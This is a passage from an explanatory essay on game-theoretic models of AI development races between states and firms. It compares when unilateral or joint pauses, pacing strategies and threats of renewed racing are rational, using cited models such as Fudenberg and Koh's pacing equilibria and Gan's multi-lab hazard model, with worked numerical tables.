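A leader that pauses gives up some of its chance of winning a race that would probably have ended safely, but it removes the danger if it still wins. The laggard's two thresholds have the same form, with *P*_win in place of *P*_lose. At *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, pausing is a state's best response only when *C* is at least the following.

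| Gap | Leader, if rival pauses | Leader, if rival races | Laggard, if rival pauses | Laggard, if rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.3 | any | any | 3.9 | 17.8 |

When two states are level, a catastrophe has to look more than five times as bad to justify a unilateral pause as it does to justify a joint one. A state that leads by about 0.29 or more does better by pausing, whatever its rival does. If the gap is 0.3 and *C* is 1, the leader's expected payoff is 0.79 if it pauses alone and 0.66 if it races. Pausing alone raises its chance of losing to the laggard from 5 to 18 percent but cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to under 3. The pause therefore loses in the sense that the leader is more likely to be overtaken, but not in either of the other two senses.

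A laggard that pauses alone at the same gap achieves almost nothing, because it would probably have lost anyway and the leader, still racing, carries nearly the whole 15 percent risk.

Roussel and colleagues divide the combinations of *C* and Δ into four regions. When the states are level, the only equilibrium below *C* = 1.6 is a race, and this region is called Preemption. The Trust region, from 1.6 to 8.9, is the stag hunt described earlier. In Safe Harmony, above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. The fourth region, Subversion, appears only when one state is well ahead. With a gap of 0.3 and *C* below 3.9, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5 to 18 percent. Above 3.9, the laggard also prefers to pause because it knows the leader will.

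Subversion is the reverse of what happens in a patent race, where a laggard that can't catch up saves its money. Here, the further behind the laggard is, the worse a catastrophe must look before it will pause. Because it is behind, its racing seldom brings victory or causes a catastrophe, and racing has no other downside in this model. Adding a financial cost would bring back the discouragement seen in patent races. At a gap of 0.3 and with *C* = 1, the laggard would stop racing if that cost were more than about 8 percent of the value of a safe win. Training frontier systems is very expensive, so a laggard that earns little from its systems may well give up, but one with paying customers or government backing may not.

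A state that "pauses" in this model behaves more like one that is pacing than one that has stopped, because when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but safely. If a leader stopped, its lead would shrink for as long as its rival continued. Each state in the model chooses only once, so the model can't show when the leader should start again.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, and conclude that such uncertainty favours a pause. Doubling σ to 0.2 does lower the thresholds for level states, from 1.6 to 0.8 for a joint pause and from 8.9 to 2.2 for a unilateral one. But someone always wins in their formulas, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins. The thresholds fall because dropping precautions gives a smaller advantage when luck matters more. The model would have to represent the chance that nobody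 can build superintelligence in another way.

### How much rests on the 15 percent risk

The 15 percent figure is an interpretation of expert surveys. The median forecasts cited for human extinction are about 5 percent. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster of that size, and an earlier survey gave a 31 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. These answers concern advanced AI in general, but the model requires the extra risk of racing compared with pausing, which none of the cited surveys measured.

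Changing *s* has an odd effect, because it sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by racing. The table gives the thresholds for level states at *W* = 1, first with both varying, as in the model, and then with the speed gain fixed at *B* = 1.5.

| Risk from racing | Joint pause, model as it stands | Unilateral pause, model as it stands | Joint pause, speed gain fixed | Unilateral pause, speed gain fixed |
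|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

A greater danger makes a joint pause easier to justify in both versions of the model, but its effect on a unilateral pause differs between them. As the model stands, a racer that takes twice the risk gets twice the boost, so a state that pauses alone at 30 percent wins less than 5 percent of the time and can do little to prevent a catastrophe. Even the leader with a gap of 0.3, which would otherwise always pause, then pauses only if *C* is at least 1.1. If the extra danger brings no extra speed, a unilateral pause becomes more attractive. To decide whether to cap alone, a state therefore needs to estimate both the danger and the time its rival saves by taking the risk.

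The paper predicts that *C* will look larger over time, citing open letters, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in 2023. This is fair evidence that people have become more worried. But *C* measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good winning would be, so it may not rise if governments fear AI more but also want it more.

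### What the winner would actually win

The winner's advantage, *W*, affects the thresholds as much as the danger does, so much of the argument over whether states should race is about the size of *W*. With level states, σ = 0.1 and a 15 percent risk, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold for *C* to 0.8 for a joint pause and 5.9 for a unilateral one. At *W* = 0.3, two level states would always prefer a joint pause to racing alone, and a unilateral pause needs a *C* of only 2.0.

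Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that states care about their capability relative to their rivals', so a state that pauses alone loses security. This implies a high *W*. In a simple version of this contest, a state's payoff is its own capability minus its rival's. If a state reaches capability 2 by racing and 1 by pausing, racing raises its payoff by 1 whatever its rival does. If both race, each gets a payoff of 0, the same as if both had paused.

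Extinction would harm both states, so their relative positions can't measure that loss. Suppose racing by either state creates an expected loss of *L* for both. A lone racer then gets 1 − *L*, and two pausing states get 0 each, so pausing is the better response to a pausing rival once *L* exceeds 1. If the rival races, pausing is still worse than racing, because the danger remains and the pausing state also takes on a disadvantage of 1. Relative payoffs therefore support racing against a rival that races, but they don't show that racing is dominant when the shared danger is large.

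Catalini and colleagues also give a reason not to equate raw capability with power. They argue that the value of AI depends on how much of its work people can check, and that checking can't keep up with what the systems do. A state that deploys systems faster than it can check them may therefore have less usable power than its lead suggests. This is somewhat reassuring for a state that caps, but not very reassuring if its rival's unchecked weapons work.

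*W* would be close to 1 if superintelligence gave its owner a *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an advantage big enough to achieve complete world domination. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner of the race would gain such an advantage. According to the paper, the race has no clear finishing line without one, and the losers may catch up later.

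In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) review arguments about how much a lead in AI would be worth. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a short lead could become enormous, and a state could run huge numbers of copies of its systems. Some analysts worry that such systems could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build a missile defence without gaps, and so remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat these methods, even methods designed by a superintelligence. Others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. New ideas must also go through procurement and production before they have any effect on a battlefield.

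These are reasonable grounds for putting *W* below 1, but a state acts on its own estimate of *W*. Rendall and colleagues accept that an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. A state that doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible may still race as insurance, since a rival's domination would be hard to reverse. These doubts help a capping state most if its rival shares them.

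*Against racing to AGI* grants that racing may be right against an opponent that is certain to race, but denies that opponents are certain to race. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American decision to race could lead China to race too.

### If the prize is decisive

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the decisive advantage for the sake of argument and argue that racing is still a mistake. They assume that states are rational, well informed about superintelligence, and concerned above all with survival. A state that races faces three dangers: its rivals may attack before it finishes, it may lose control of what it builds, and, if it keeps control, the few people who command the system may end its democracy. If a state had a 70 percent chance of avoiding each danger, it would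 avoid all three only about a third of the time.

They argue that the assumptions used to justify racing also make it dangerous. For superintelligence to give a decisive advantage, its capabilities must grow very suddenly, or other states would keep up with projects of their own. But losing control is also most likely during a sudden leap. And a weapon that could neutralize another country's nuclear deterrent would give that country a reason to attack first. A racing state could avoid such an attack if its rivals didn't understand what it was building, but that contradicts the assumption that they are well informed. It could try to keep the project secret, but the paper considers this impossible at the necessary scale. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win the race themselves, but then the race would be close and victory far from certain.

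Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, another name for the stag hunt. They recommend a system for verifying that no state is building superintelligence. They expect it to work because such a project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy.

That expectation is the weakest part of the case. Companies have so far built the leading systems and sold them throughout the economy, using the same data centres and methods that a superintelligence project would need. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is also much harder to count than planes or missiles. A trust dilemma, like any stag hunt, gives no reason to adopt a unilateral cap when the rival is racing.

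Another objection is that fear alone could start the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which states race although they expect to be worse off than if nobody did, because coming second would be even worse than coming first. According to the paper, voluntary pause agreements probably wouldn't help, since they leave the payoffs unchanged. This is a good objection to a bare promise, but it doesn't rule out an agreement that each state can verify, because a state with a negative expected payoff from racing would have no reason to race if it were sure that its rival wouldn't.

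In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a different way to change the payoffs. They argue that rivals can lower the value of racing by threatening to sabotage any state's attempt to dominate through AI. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with a 20 percent risk, the expected payoff was 6.4 for a lone racer and 5 for each side if both capped. Suppose sabotage leaves the racer with 2. Capping then becomes the best response to a capping rival if the chance of sabotage is above about 32 percent.

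Sabotage could help even a state that caps alone, because the state can threaten a rival's data centres without racing itself, but the threat has to be believable. Katzke and Futerman think a state might well risk a limited cyber or conventional attack to avoid permanent insecurity. They see this willingness to attack as a reason to expect war, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors hope it will keep the peace. Who is right depends partly on whether the racing state would stop when threatened or protect its data centres and carry on. Rendall and colleagues also warn that, because cyberattacks can be secret, a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

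The threat of sabotage also depends on the size of the prize, which is disputed. Few states would risk a war to stop a rival from gaining a modest advantage. An attack may be worth the risk if the advantage would be decisive, but the sudden leap that makes it decisive may leave rivals too little time to notice the project and stop it. Sabotage therefore works best against a rival that is moving towards a decisive advantage slowly enough to be noticed in time. Companies can hardly use the threat at all, because a laboratory can't lawfully attack a competitor's data centre.

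## Races in which firms can slow down and resume

A company that slows down can threaten to speed up again if its rival does, but a model in which each side chooses only once leaves out this threat. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment and can see each other's speed. They ask when firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to.

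### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm's capability, *A*, is the sum of its past development speeds, which can range from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold, *X*, is the most capability that safety research and institutions can handle at a given time. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A firm at the threshold can stay there by developing at speed *g*. If it races, it rises above the threshold at speed 1 − *g*.

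The danger depends on *D*, which is how far the frontier is above the threshold. There is no danger when *D* is zero or negative. When *D* is positive, both firms face the same hazard rate, λ(*D*), which may jump at the threshold and never falls as *D* grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, firm *i*, whose rival is firm *j*, earns profit at the rate

exp(α*A*_i − β*A*_j)

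where exp(*x*) means e to the power *x*. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. Development costs nothing. Each firm discounts future profit at a rate *r*, which has to exceed α − β, or two racing firms would be infinitely valuable.

In this contest, the leading firm earns extra profit for as long as it stays ahead, and the firm behind still earns something. There is no finish line, unlike in a patent race.

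### The racing and pacing strategies

Fudenberg and Koh first look for Markov perfect equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each firm's choice depends only on the current state of the race (the two capabilities and the threshold), and neither firm can gain by changing its strategy in any state, even one that the race would never reach.

The racing strategy is to develop at speed 1 in every state. The pacing strategy depends on a firm's position:

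- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A leader chooses its best reply to a follower that is racing. It may keep racing, or slow down and let the follower draw level.
- Firms that are level race if they are below the threshold and keep to speed *g* if they are on it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race.

The follower adds no danger by racing while it stays below the frontier. If it slowed down, the leader would be less willing to wait for it.

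The value of racing depends on how the hazard changes as the frontier moves away from the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this in one number, the *effective hazard*. It is the constant hazard that would make racing forever from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the true, changing hazard. If *R* is the value of joint racing from the threshold, as a multiple of a firm's current profit, then

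λ_eff = 1/*R* − (*r* − α + β)

If the hazard has the same value everywhere above the threshold, the effective hazard is simply that value.

### Where the two cutoffs come from

The cutoffs are easiest to derive with a constant hazard, λ. A profit that grows at rate *a* and faces that hazard is worth 1/(*r* − *a* + λ) times its current level.

When both firms race, their profits grow at rate α − β, so each firm is worth 1/(*r* − α + β + λ). When both pace on the threshold, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β) but they face no danger, so each is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)). Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

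λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. If the hazard is lower than this, pacing can't last. A firm on the threshold that starts to race will get at least the value of joint racing, because the hazard will be no higher than if both raced, and the worst its rival can do is keep level.

The second cutoff comes from a leader on the threshold whose rival is behind and always races. If the leader races too, its profit grows at rate α − β and it faces the hazard λ. If it paces, its profit grows at *g*α − β, but nobody is in danger until the rival catches up. The rival's progress costs the leader β either way, so it drops out of the comparison. The leader therefore gains from pacing for a while when

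λ > (1 − *g*)α

Fudenberg and Koh prove that the same cutoffs, with λ_eff in place of λ, apply when the hazard rises with distance but not at an increasing rate.

| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | yes | no |
| Between the cutoffs, or equal to either | yes | yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | no | yes |

The theorem compares only these two strategies, so above the second cutoff there may be other equilibria that involve some racing.

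Firms can sustain pacing only if the hazard outweighs the lost growth. If two firms' profits would grow 10 percentage points a year faster with racing than with pacing, racing must carry a risk of disaster of more than about 10 percent a year. By comparison, the median forecasts of human extinction from AI mentioned earlier are about 5 percent in total, not per year. A disaster that ends two firms' profits could be much smaller than extinction, and so more likely, but firms in a fast-growing market may still be below the first cutoff.

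Fiercer competition makes mutual restraint possible at lower hazards, though it doesn't make racing less stable. The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β, so if a rival's progress does more damage, the first cutoff falls and the second stays where it is. Growing together is worth less when each firm's gains come at the other's expense, so the firms give up less by pacing. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, by contrast, more enmity always meant more danger.

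### A lone cap in numbers

Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5 in one of their examples. With these values, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it were 30 years, the firms would discount at 10 percent a year, and the cutoffs would be hazards of about 1.7 and 3.3 percent a year.

Suppose the hazard is 0.75 everywhere above the threshold, and two firms start at the threshold and each choose one speed to keep forever. The payoffs below are calculated from the model's formulas, not taken from the paper, and are multiples of a firm's initial profit.

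| | B paces forever | B races forever |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces forever** | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.267, 0.444 |
| **A races forever** | 0.444, 0.267 | 0.364, 0.364 |

If firm A paces alone, it gets 1/(*r* + β − α*g* + 0.75), or 0.267. Firm B, which is still racing, sets the hazard, so A faces the same danger as if both firms raced, while A's profit stays flat and B's grows. The cap therefore loses in all three senses. With these formulas, a permanent lone cap from a level start yields less than racing at any hazard.

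The table is a prisoner's dilemma, yet pacing is an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.75, which lies between the cutoffs. The results differ because, in the table, B can't react to A. A gets 0.444 from racing only if B goes on pacing forever. If B starts racing as soon as A does, A gets 0.364, less than the 0.400 it gets when both pace. Pacing is stable at this hazard because each firm keeps its cap only as long as the other does.

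Above the second cutoff, both firms can keep unilateral caps without threatening to resume racing if the other does. At a hazard of 1.5, for example, a firm that races against a permanent pacer gets 0.333, which is less than it would get by pacing too. But if the rival races whatever happens, a firm that starts level with it still does worse by capping permanently (0.222) than by racing (0.286).

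### When a leader slows down for a while

A firm that is ahead can also pace until its rival catches up and then resume racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader on the threshold has a lead of 0.1 over a rival that always races. The hazard rises steadily with distance, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Pacing and then racing gives the leader a payoff of 0.3396, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing throughout, because it gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. The loss is small compared with that from a permanent lone cap, because the leader drops its cap once it no longer protects anyone.

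The gain from pacing for a time *h*, before the rival catches up, is

(1 − e^(−*Bh*))(1/*B* − *R*), with *B* = *r* + β − α*g*

The term 1/*B*, which is 0.333 in this example, is what the leader would get if it could pace safely and stay ahead of a racing rival forever. The first bracket is always positive, so the leader gains by slowing down when 1/*B* exceeds *R*, the value of racing. This happens exactly when the effective hazard is above the second cutoff.

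The next table gives the payoffs for the same leader when the hazard is constant, again calculated from the model.

| The leader's course | Hazard 0.75 | Hazard 0.9 | Hazard 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races throughout | 0.364 | 0.345 | 0.286 |
| Paces until caught, then races | 0.350 | 0.340 | 0.307 |
| Paces forever while the rival races | 0.297 | 0.291 | 0.272 |
| Paces until caught, then both pace | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.370 |

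At a hazard of 1.5, the leader gains from slowing down even though its rival will never do the same. While the rival is behind, the leader alone controls the frontier and can keep both firms out of danger. Once the rival catches up, the leader loses that control and does better to race again. Level firms never have this control, so a temporary unilateral cap can benefit a leader but not them. Racing in every state also stops being an equilibrium above the second cutoff, because a leader would gain by slowing down while it is ahead.

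In the bottom row, where the hazard is 0.75, racing gives the leader 0.364. Slowing down gives it 0.370 if the rival stops racing after catching up and 0.350 if the rival doesn't, so the leader should slow down only if it is fairly confident that the rival will stop racing.

A large lead makes this leader less willing to slow down. At a hazard of 0.75, a leader on the threshold with a lead of more than about 0.13 prefers to race forever, because slowing down would mean waiting longer for its rival and giving up more growth. Roussel and colleagues' model gave the opposite result, because a leader far enough ahead could pause and still win. Which result applies to AI depends on whether a leader can still collect a decisive prize after a pause, or earns only profits that fall as its lead shrinks. Above the second cutoff, a leader on the threshold slows down however large its lead is.

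### When the frontier is already above the threshold

Firms that adopt the pacing strategy don't always slow down. If two firms are level and already above the threshold, they would have to stop completely to let safety catch up. While they waited, they would not grow and the danger would continue. At a hazard of 0.75, they will stop only if the wait is shorter than about 0.085 units of time, or roughly two and a half years if the unit is 30 years. Otherwise, they race forever. At a hazard of 1.5, they will wait for up to about seven years.

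This result suggests that firms may not start to hold back once the danger is obvious. They have the strongest interest in a cap while the frontier is at the threshold or just above it. If the frontier moves much further, they can lose more by waiting than they would gain, even though both would have preferred to hold back from the beginning.

A leader already above the threshold may also go further before it stops. Fudenberg and Koh show a case where the effective hazard is slightly above the second cutoff, and the leader's best plan is to race a little longer, then pause, then pace. This can happen when the hazard rises gradually, because the first steps beyond the threshold add little danger. With a constant hazard, a leader either slows down at once or never does.

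### The threat of renewed racing

The pacing strategy is forgiving. If a firm breaks away, its rival chases it, and the two can resume pacing once they are level. Fudenberg and Koh also study a harsher rule, the *grim trigger*, under which both firms pace until either one stops pacing, and then both race forever. Because the firms' choices under this rule depend on the history of the race, the right test is subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires that the firms would carry out their threats if a firm stopped pacing.

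Racing forever would also hurt the firm that threatens it, so its rival might doubt the threat. The threat is credible if racing is the best reply to a rival that races. For each unit of capability a firm gives up, the logarithm of its profit falls by at least α, and the total hazard it faces over the race falls by at most the highest possible hazard rate divided by 1 − *g*. If the hazard rate never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, the loss is at least as large as the reduction in hazard, so the firm will carry out its threat.

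Suppose the hazard stays within that limit and the firms start level on the threshold. Permanent joint pacing is then possible exactly when continuing to pace is worth at least as much to each firm as starting to race together, at every capability level they would reach by pacing. This condition is necessary because a firm for which it failed at some level could do better by racing there, whatever its rival did. It is also sufficient, because a firm that breaks away meets a racing rival at once and gets no more than it would have by pacing.

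With the exponential profit formula, the condition is the same at every level and reduces to λ_eff ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is the first cutoff, so the harsh threat achieves nothing that the forgiving strategy can't. The condition also covers other profit formulas, provided that a firm's own progress always raises its profit in at least the proportion α and its rival's progress never helps it. With those formulas, it may hold today but fail later. For example, if racing would become far more profitable once AI systems could do AI research, permanent pacing would not be an equilibrium, even if both firms currently preferred it to racing.

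The threat is weaker if firms learn of each other's moves only after a delay, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before the others find out, but it can still work if the delay is short. It also requires that a firm can restart after stopping. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by the same two economists, stopping is permanent, but they note that threats to resume could support early stopping if firms could restart.

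Threats can also support other arrangements, some more dangerous than pacing. If the hazard lies between the cutoffs and the firms are patient enough (*r* + λ < α), they can take turns, with one racing while the other waits. Both then earn more than they would by pacing, but the frontier spends time above the threshold, so the agreement the firms prefer may not be the safest one they could keep.

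Below the first cutoff, permanent pacing is impossible, but firms don't necessarily race all the time. Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms always race if they start level on the threshold and *r* + λ_eff is greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the example above, *r* + λ_eff would have to be more than 5, but *r* is 3 and λ_eff is below the cutoff of 0.5, so the sum is less than 3.5. The proof therefore doesn't rule out partial or temporary restraint here.

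Fear of disaster also limits how dangerous an equilibrium can be. If a firm pauses, its rival controls the frontier, and the rival has its own reason to keep the hazard down because a disaster would end its profits too. Pausing therefore guarantees each firm a minimum payoff. A sufficiently dangerous race would give the firms less than that, so it can't be an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh use this argument to derive an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date, for firms that start level on the threshold with *g* above one half and *r* above α.

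### Faster safety, higher hazard and patience

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all make pacing easier to sustain and racing less stable, or have no effect. A higher hazard has the simplest effect, since it lowers the value of racing without changing the value of pacing on the threshold.

Faster safety progress discourages racing by making pacing quicker. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the numerical example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a constant hazard of 0.75. Faster safety progress also encourages racing by making it less dangerous, because the frontier pulls away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this second effect never outweighs the first, as long as the hazard doesn't rise ever more steeply with distance.

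Even very fast safety progress may not rule out racing. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. With *g* at 0.5, a calculation from the model shows that pacing becomes an equilibrium when the hazard rises by about 2.9 per unit of distance, and racing stops being an equilibrium at about 7.5. As *g* approaches 1, these figures fall only to 2 and 4. If the hazard rises by 3 per unit of distance, racing therefore remains an equilibrium however fast safety advances.

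When the hazard grows during the race, a more patient firm values racing less relative to pacing, because it gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years. When the hazard is constant, patience doesn't affect the cutoffs.

### When the labs do the safety research

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, neither firm can speed up safety progress. In Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the labs' own safety research builds up knowledge that makes all their later systems less dangerous. Each lab divides its computing power among its customers, safety research and capability research. It chooses a share for capability research and keeps it constant from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

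The numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan takes several of them from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a period of 18 months at full speed and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that three racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and sets the value of arriving early so that the model produces this result.

A 25 percent increase in the productivity of safety research would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same speed. But because development is now less dangerous, they raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements that Gan tries, faster racing cancels between a quarter and a third of the safety gain. The labs also race faster if each has to spend 25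 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5. They put all of the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the risk is still 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under the same safety spending and a common limit on speed.

This result appears opposite to Fudenberg and Koh's because the two models allow different responses. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed for the whole period, so it can't reward a rival for holding back or punish it for not doing so, and better safety only makes speed less risky. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace together, and better safety lets them do so at a higher speed. Money spent on safety research is therefore more likely to slow a race if the labs can see and respond to each other's choices.

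Both models also leave out the possibility that safety researchers need to study the newest systems. Gan's equations allow safety research to become more productive as AI systems improve, but the calculations keep its productivity constant. If productivity does rise with better systems, a pause would also slow safety progress, and firms waiting above the threshold would have to wait longer.

### More than two labs

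Gan measures the incentive to race by how much danger a month's delay would have to remove before a lab would accept it. For *N* labs, this hurdle is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *r* is now a monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and π is that prize's share of the industry's value. If one rule set the same speed for every lab, with the aim of maximising their combined payoff, the hurdle would be only *r*.

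In the three-lab scenario, a lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of this threshold, and another 0.5 arises because each lab bears only a third of the harm its speed does to the industry. The contest for the prize accounts for the other 7.5. The threshold is 5.0 points with two labs and 10.6 with four. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five.

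Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that more firms meant more danger, but their firms divide a fixed pool of resources, whereas each of Gan's labs brings its own. Gan's result comes partly from assuming that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, so each lab's contribution shrinks as others join. If each lab's contribution is fixed instead, labs may slow down as more enter, although the total risk still rises in every case that Gan calculates, up to five labs.

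A unilateral cap lowers the chance of catastrophe in this model. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research almost to zero, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they devote to such research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three labs made the same cut, it would fall to 6 percent, so the lone lab achieves 27 percent of the reduction that all three could achieve together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that starts level with a rival that never stops racing achieves none of the possible reduction.

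Most of this difference comes from an assumption about who creates the risk. Gan assumes that each lab creates a third of the industry's hazard. Gan's figures imply that the cap would lower the risk to about 61 percent even if the rivals didn't slow down at all, so the rivals' response accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points. If the risk depended on the frontier alone, the lone lab would reduce it only to the extent that every rival at the frontier slowed down. For the same reason, a third firm that kept racing would eliminate all the safety that Fudenberg and Koh's two firms would otherwise gain from pacing.

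### When nobody knows the hazard

Fudenberg and Koh's firms know where the safety threshold is and how fast the hazard rises beyond it. In *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, Barrett (2012) found that countries can easily coordinate to stay below a climate threshold if they know exactly where it is and avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs. Each country then has a strong reason to stop just short of the threshold. Coordination typically collapses if the threshold's location is uncertain, because emitting a little more then raises the risk only slightly. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be has no such effect.

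The comparison with AI isn't exact, because pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't need a sudden jump in danger at the threshold. In the numerical example, pacing requires both firms to believe that the hazard is at least 0.5. If A believes it is 0.75 and B believes it is 0.4, B races, because it expects 0.417 from joint racing and 0.400 from joint pacing. The firm with the lower estimate therefore determines whether the two can pace.

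Estimates of the danger from AI vary widely. Besides the AI Futures Project's 75 percent, Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. The survey medians mentioned earlier are far lower. These figures don't all refer to the same event or period, but two firms could easily choose different ones and reach opposite conclusions about whether to pace.

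### When a disaster costs more than lost profit

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster matters to a firm only because it ends the firm's own profits. They point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. In a small extension of the numerical example, at a hazard of 0.4, just below the first cutoff, pacing becomes the better choice once a firm counts an additional loss equal to a quarter of its own value. At a hazard of 0.1, the additional loss has to be four times the firm's value.

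A disaster that killed large numbers of people would be far worse than that for society. A government would probably count more of the harm than a company would, which matters because Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A chief executive who takes the harm seriously may pace where one who considers only profit would race, but if only one firm paces, the other will set the hazard for both.

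Gan's common rule has the same limitation. It maximises the labs' own payoffs, leaving out the benefits to customers and the losses that a catastrophe would cause to everyone else. If those losses were large, the labs' jointly preferred speed would still be too fast for the rest of the world. Legal liability could make firms count more of the harm, but only for disasters that both the firm and the courts survive.

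## What rivals can see, and how far they trust each other

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* begins with this exchange.

Both men were describing a conditional cap. To keep one, a lab has to find out whether its rivals are keeping theirs and think they probably will. The firms in the last section could do both because they saw each other's speed at once and knew their rival was rational. *Racing to Ruin* first removes the instant information about speed, and then the trust that the rival is rational.

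### When stopping is final

In this model, two firms develop at full speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot restart. The hazard comes from developing new capability, so it ends once both firms have stopped. It depends on the frontier and never falls as the frontier advances.

Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue. Another moment of development raises all of the second firm's later profits by some proportion but brings a small chance of losing them all. The firm should continue while its proportional profit growth is higher than the hazard rate, and stop when the two are equal. The discount rate doesn't matter, because it affects the gain and the loss equally.

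This comparison gives two limits on how far the frontier can go:

- The frontier goes at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never left the start.
- It goes no further than the point where two level firms' own profit growth has fallen to the hazard rate.

In one of the paper's examples, each firm earns a market share of a prize that grows with the firm's own capability. A firm's progress raises its prize at a rate of 0.3. When the firms are level, progress also raises the firm's share at a rate of 0.5, so its profit grows at 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 and rises exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The stopping points and chances of disaster below are calculated from the paper's formulas.

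| Stopping point | Capability reached | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Best for both firms together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit | 3.5 | 78% |

At the upper limit, when one firm sees its rival stop, it stops immediately too. A firm developing alone there would have no reason to continue, since the hazard already cancels its profit growth. Each firm can therefore stop, knowing that the other will see this and do the same. If a firm continued instead, its best outcome would be for its rival to stay where it was, and even then the firm would do worse than by stopping. The same argument works for more than two firms.

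Perfect monitoring ends the race, but it may do so very late. Both firms would gain by stopping together at 1.0, but neither can trust the other to stop there, because each would keep going if its rival stopped.

A firm that stops unilaterally at the very start is overtaken and, with these numbers, earns less than if it had gone on to the upper limit. But its stopping makes everyone safer, because its rival quickly takes most of the market, has little more share to win, and stops at 1.9 instead of 3.5. If market share depends more sharply on capability, stopping before the upper limit can even be the first firm's most profitable choice, despite being overtaken, because its rival then stops sooner as well.

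With the exponential profits of the last section, a rival's position does not affect a firm's own profit growth, so the two limits are the same. Both firms stop when the hazard reaches α, and a firm that stops earlier does not change the frontier. In the resumable race, if safety stayed constant, the two hazard cutoffs would be α − β and α. When the hazard is between these cutoffs, firms that can restart can hold each other back, while firms that stop for good would still be racing.

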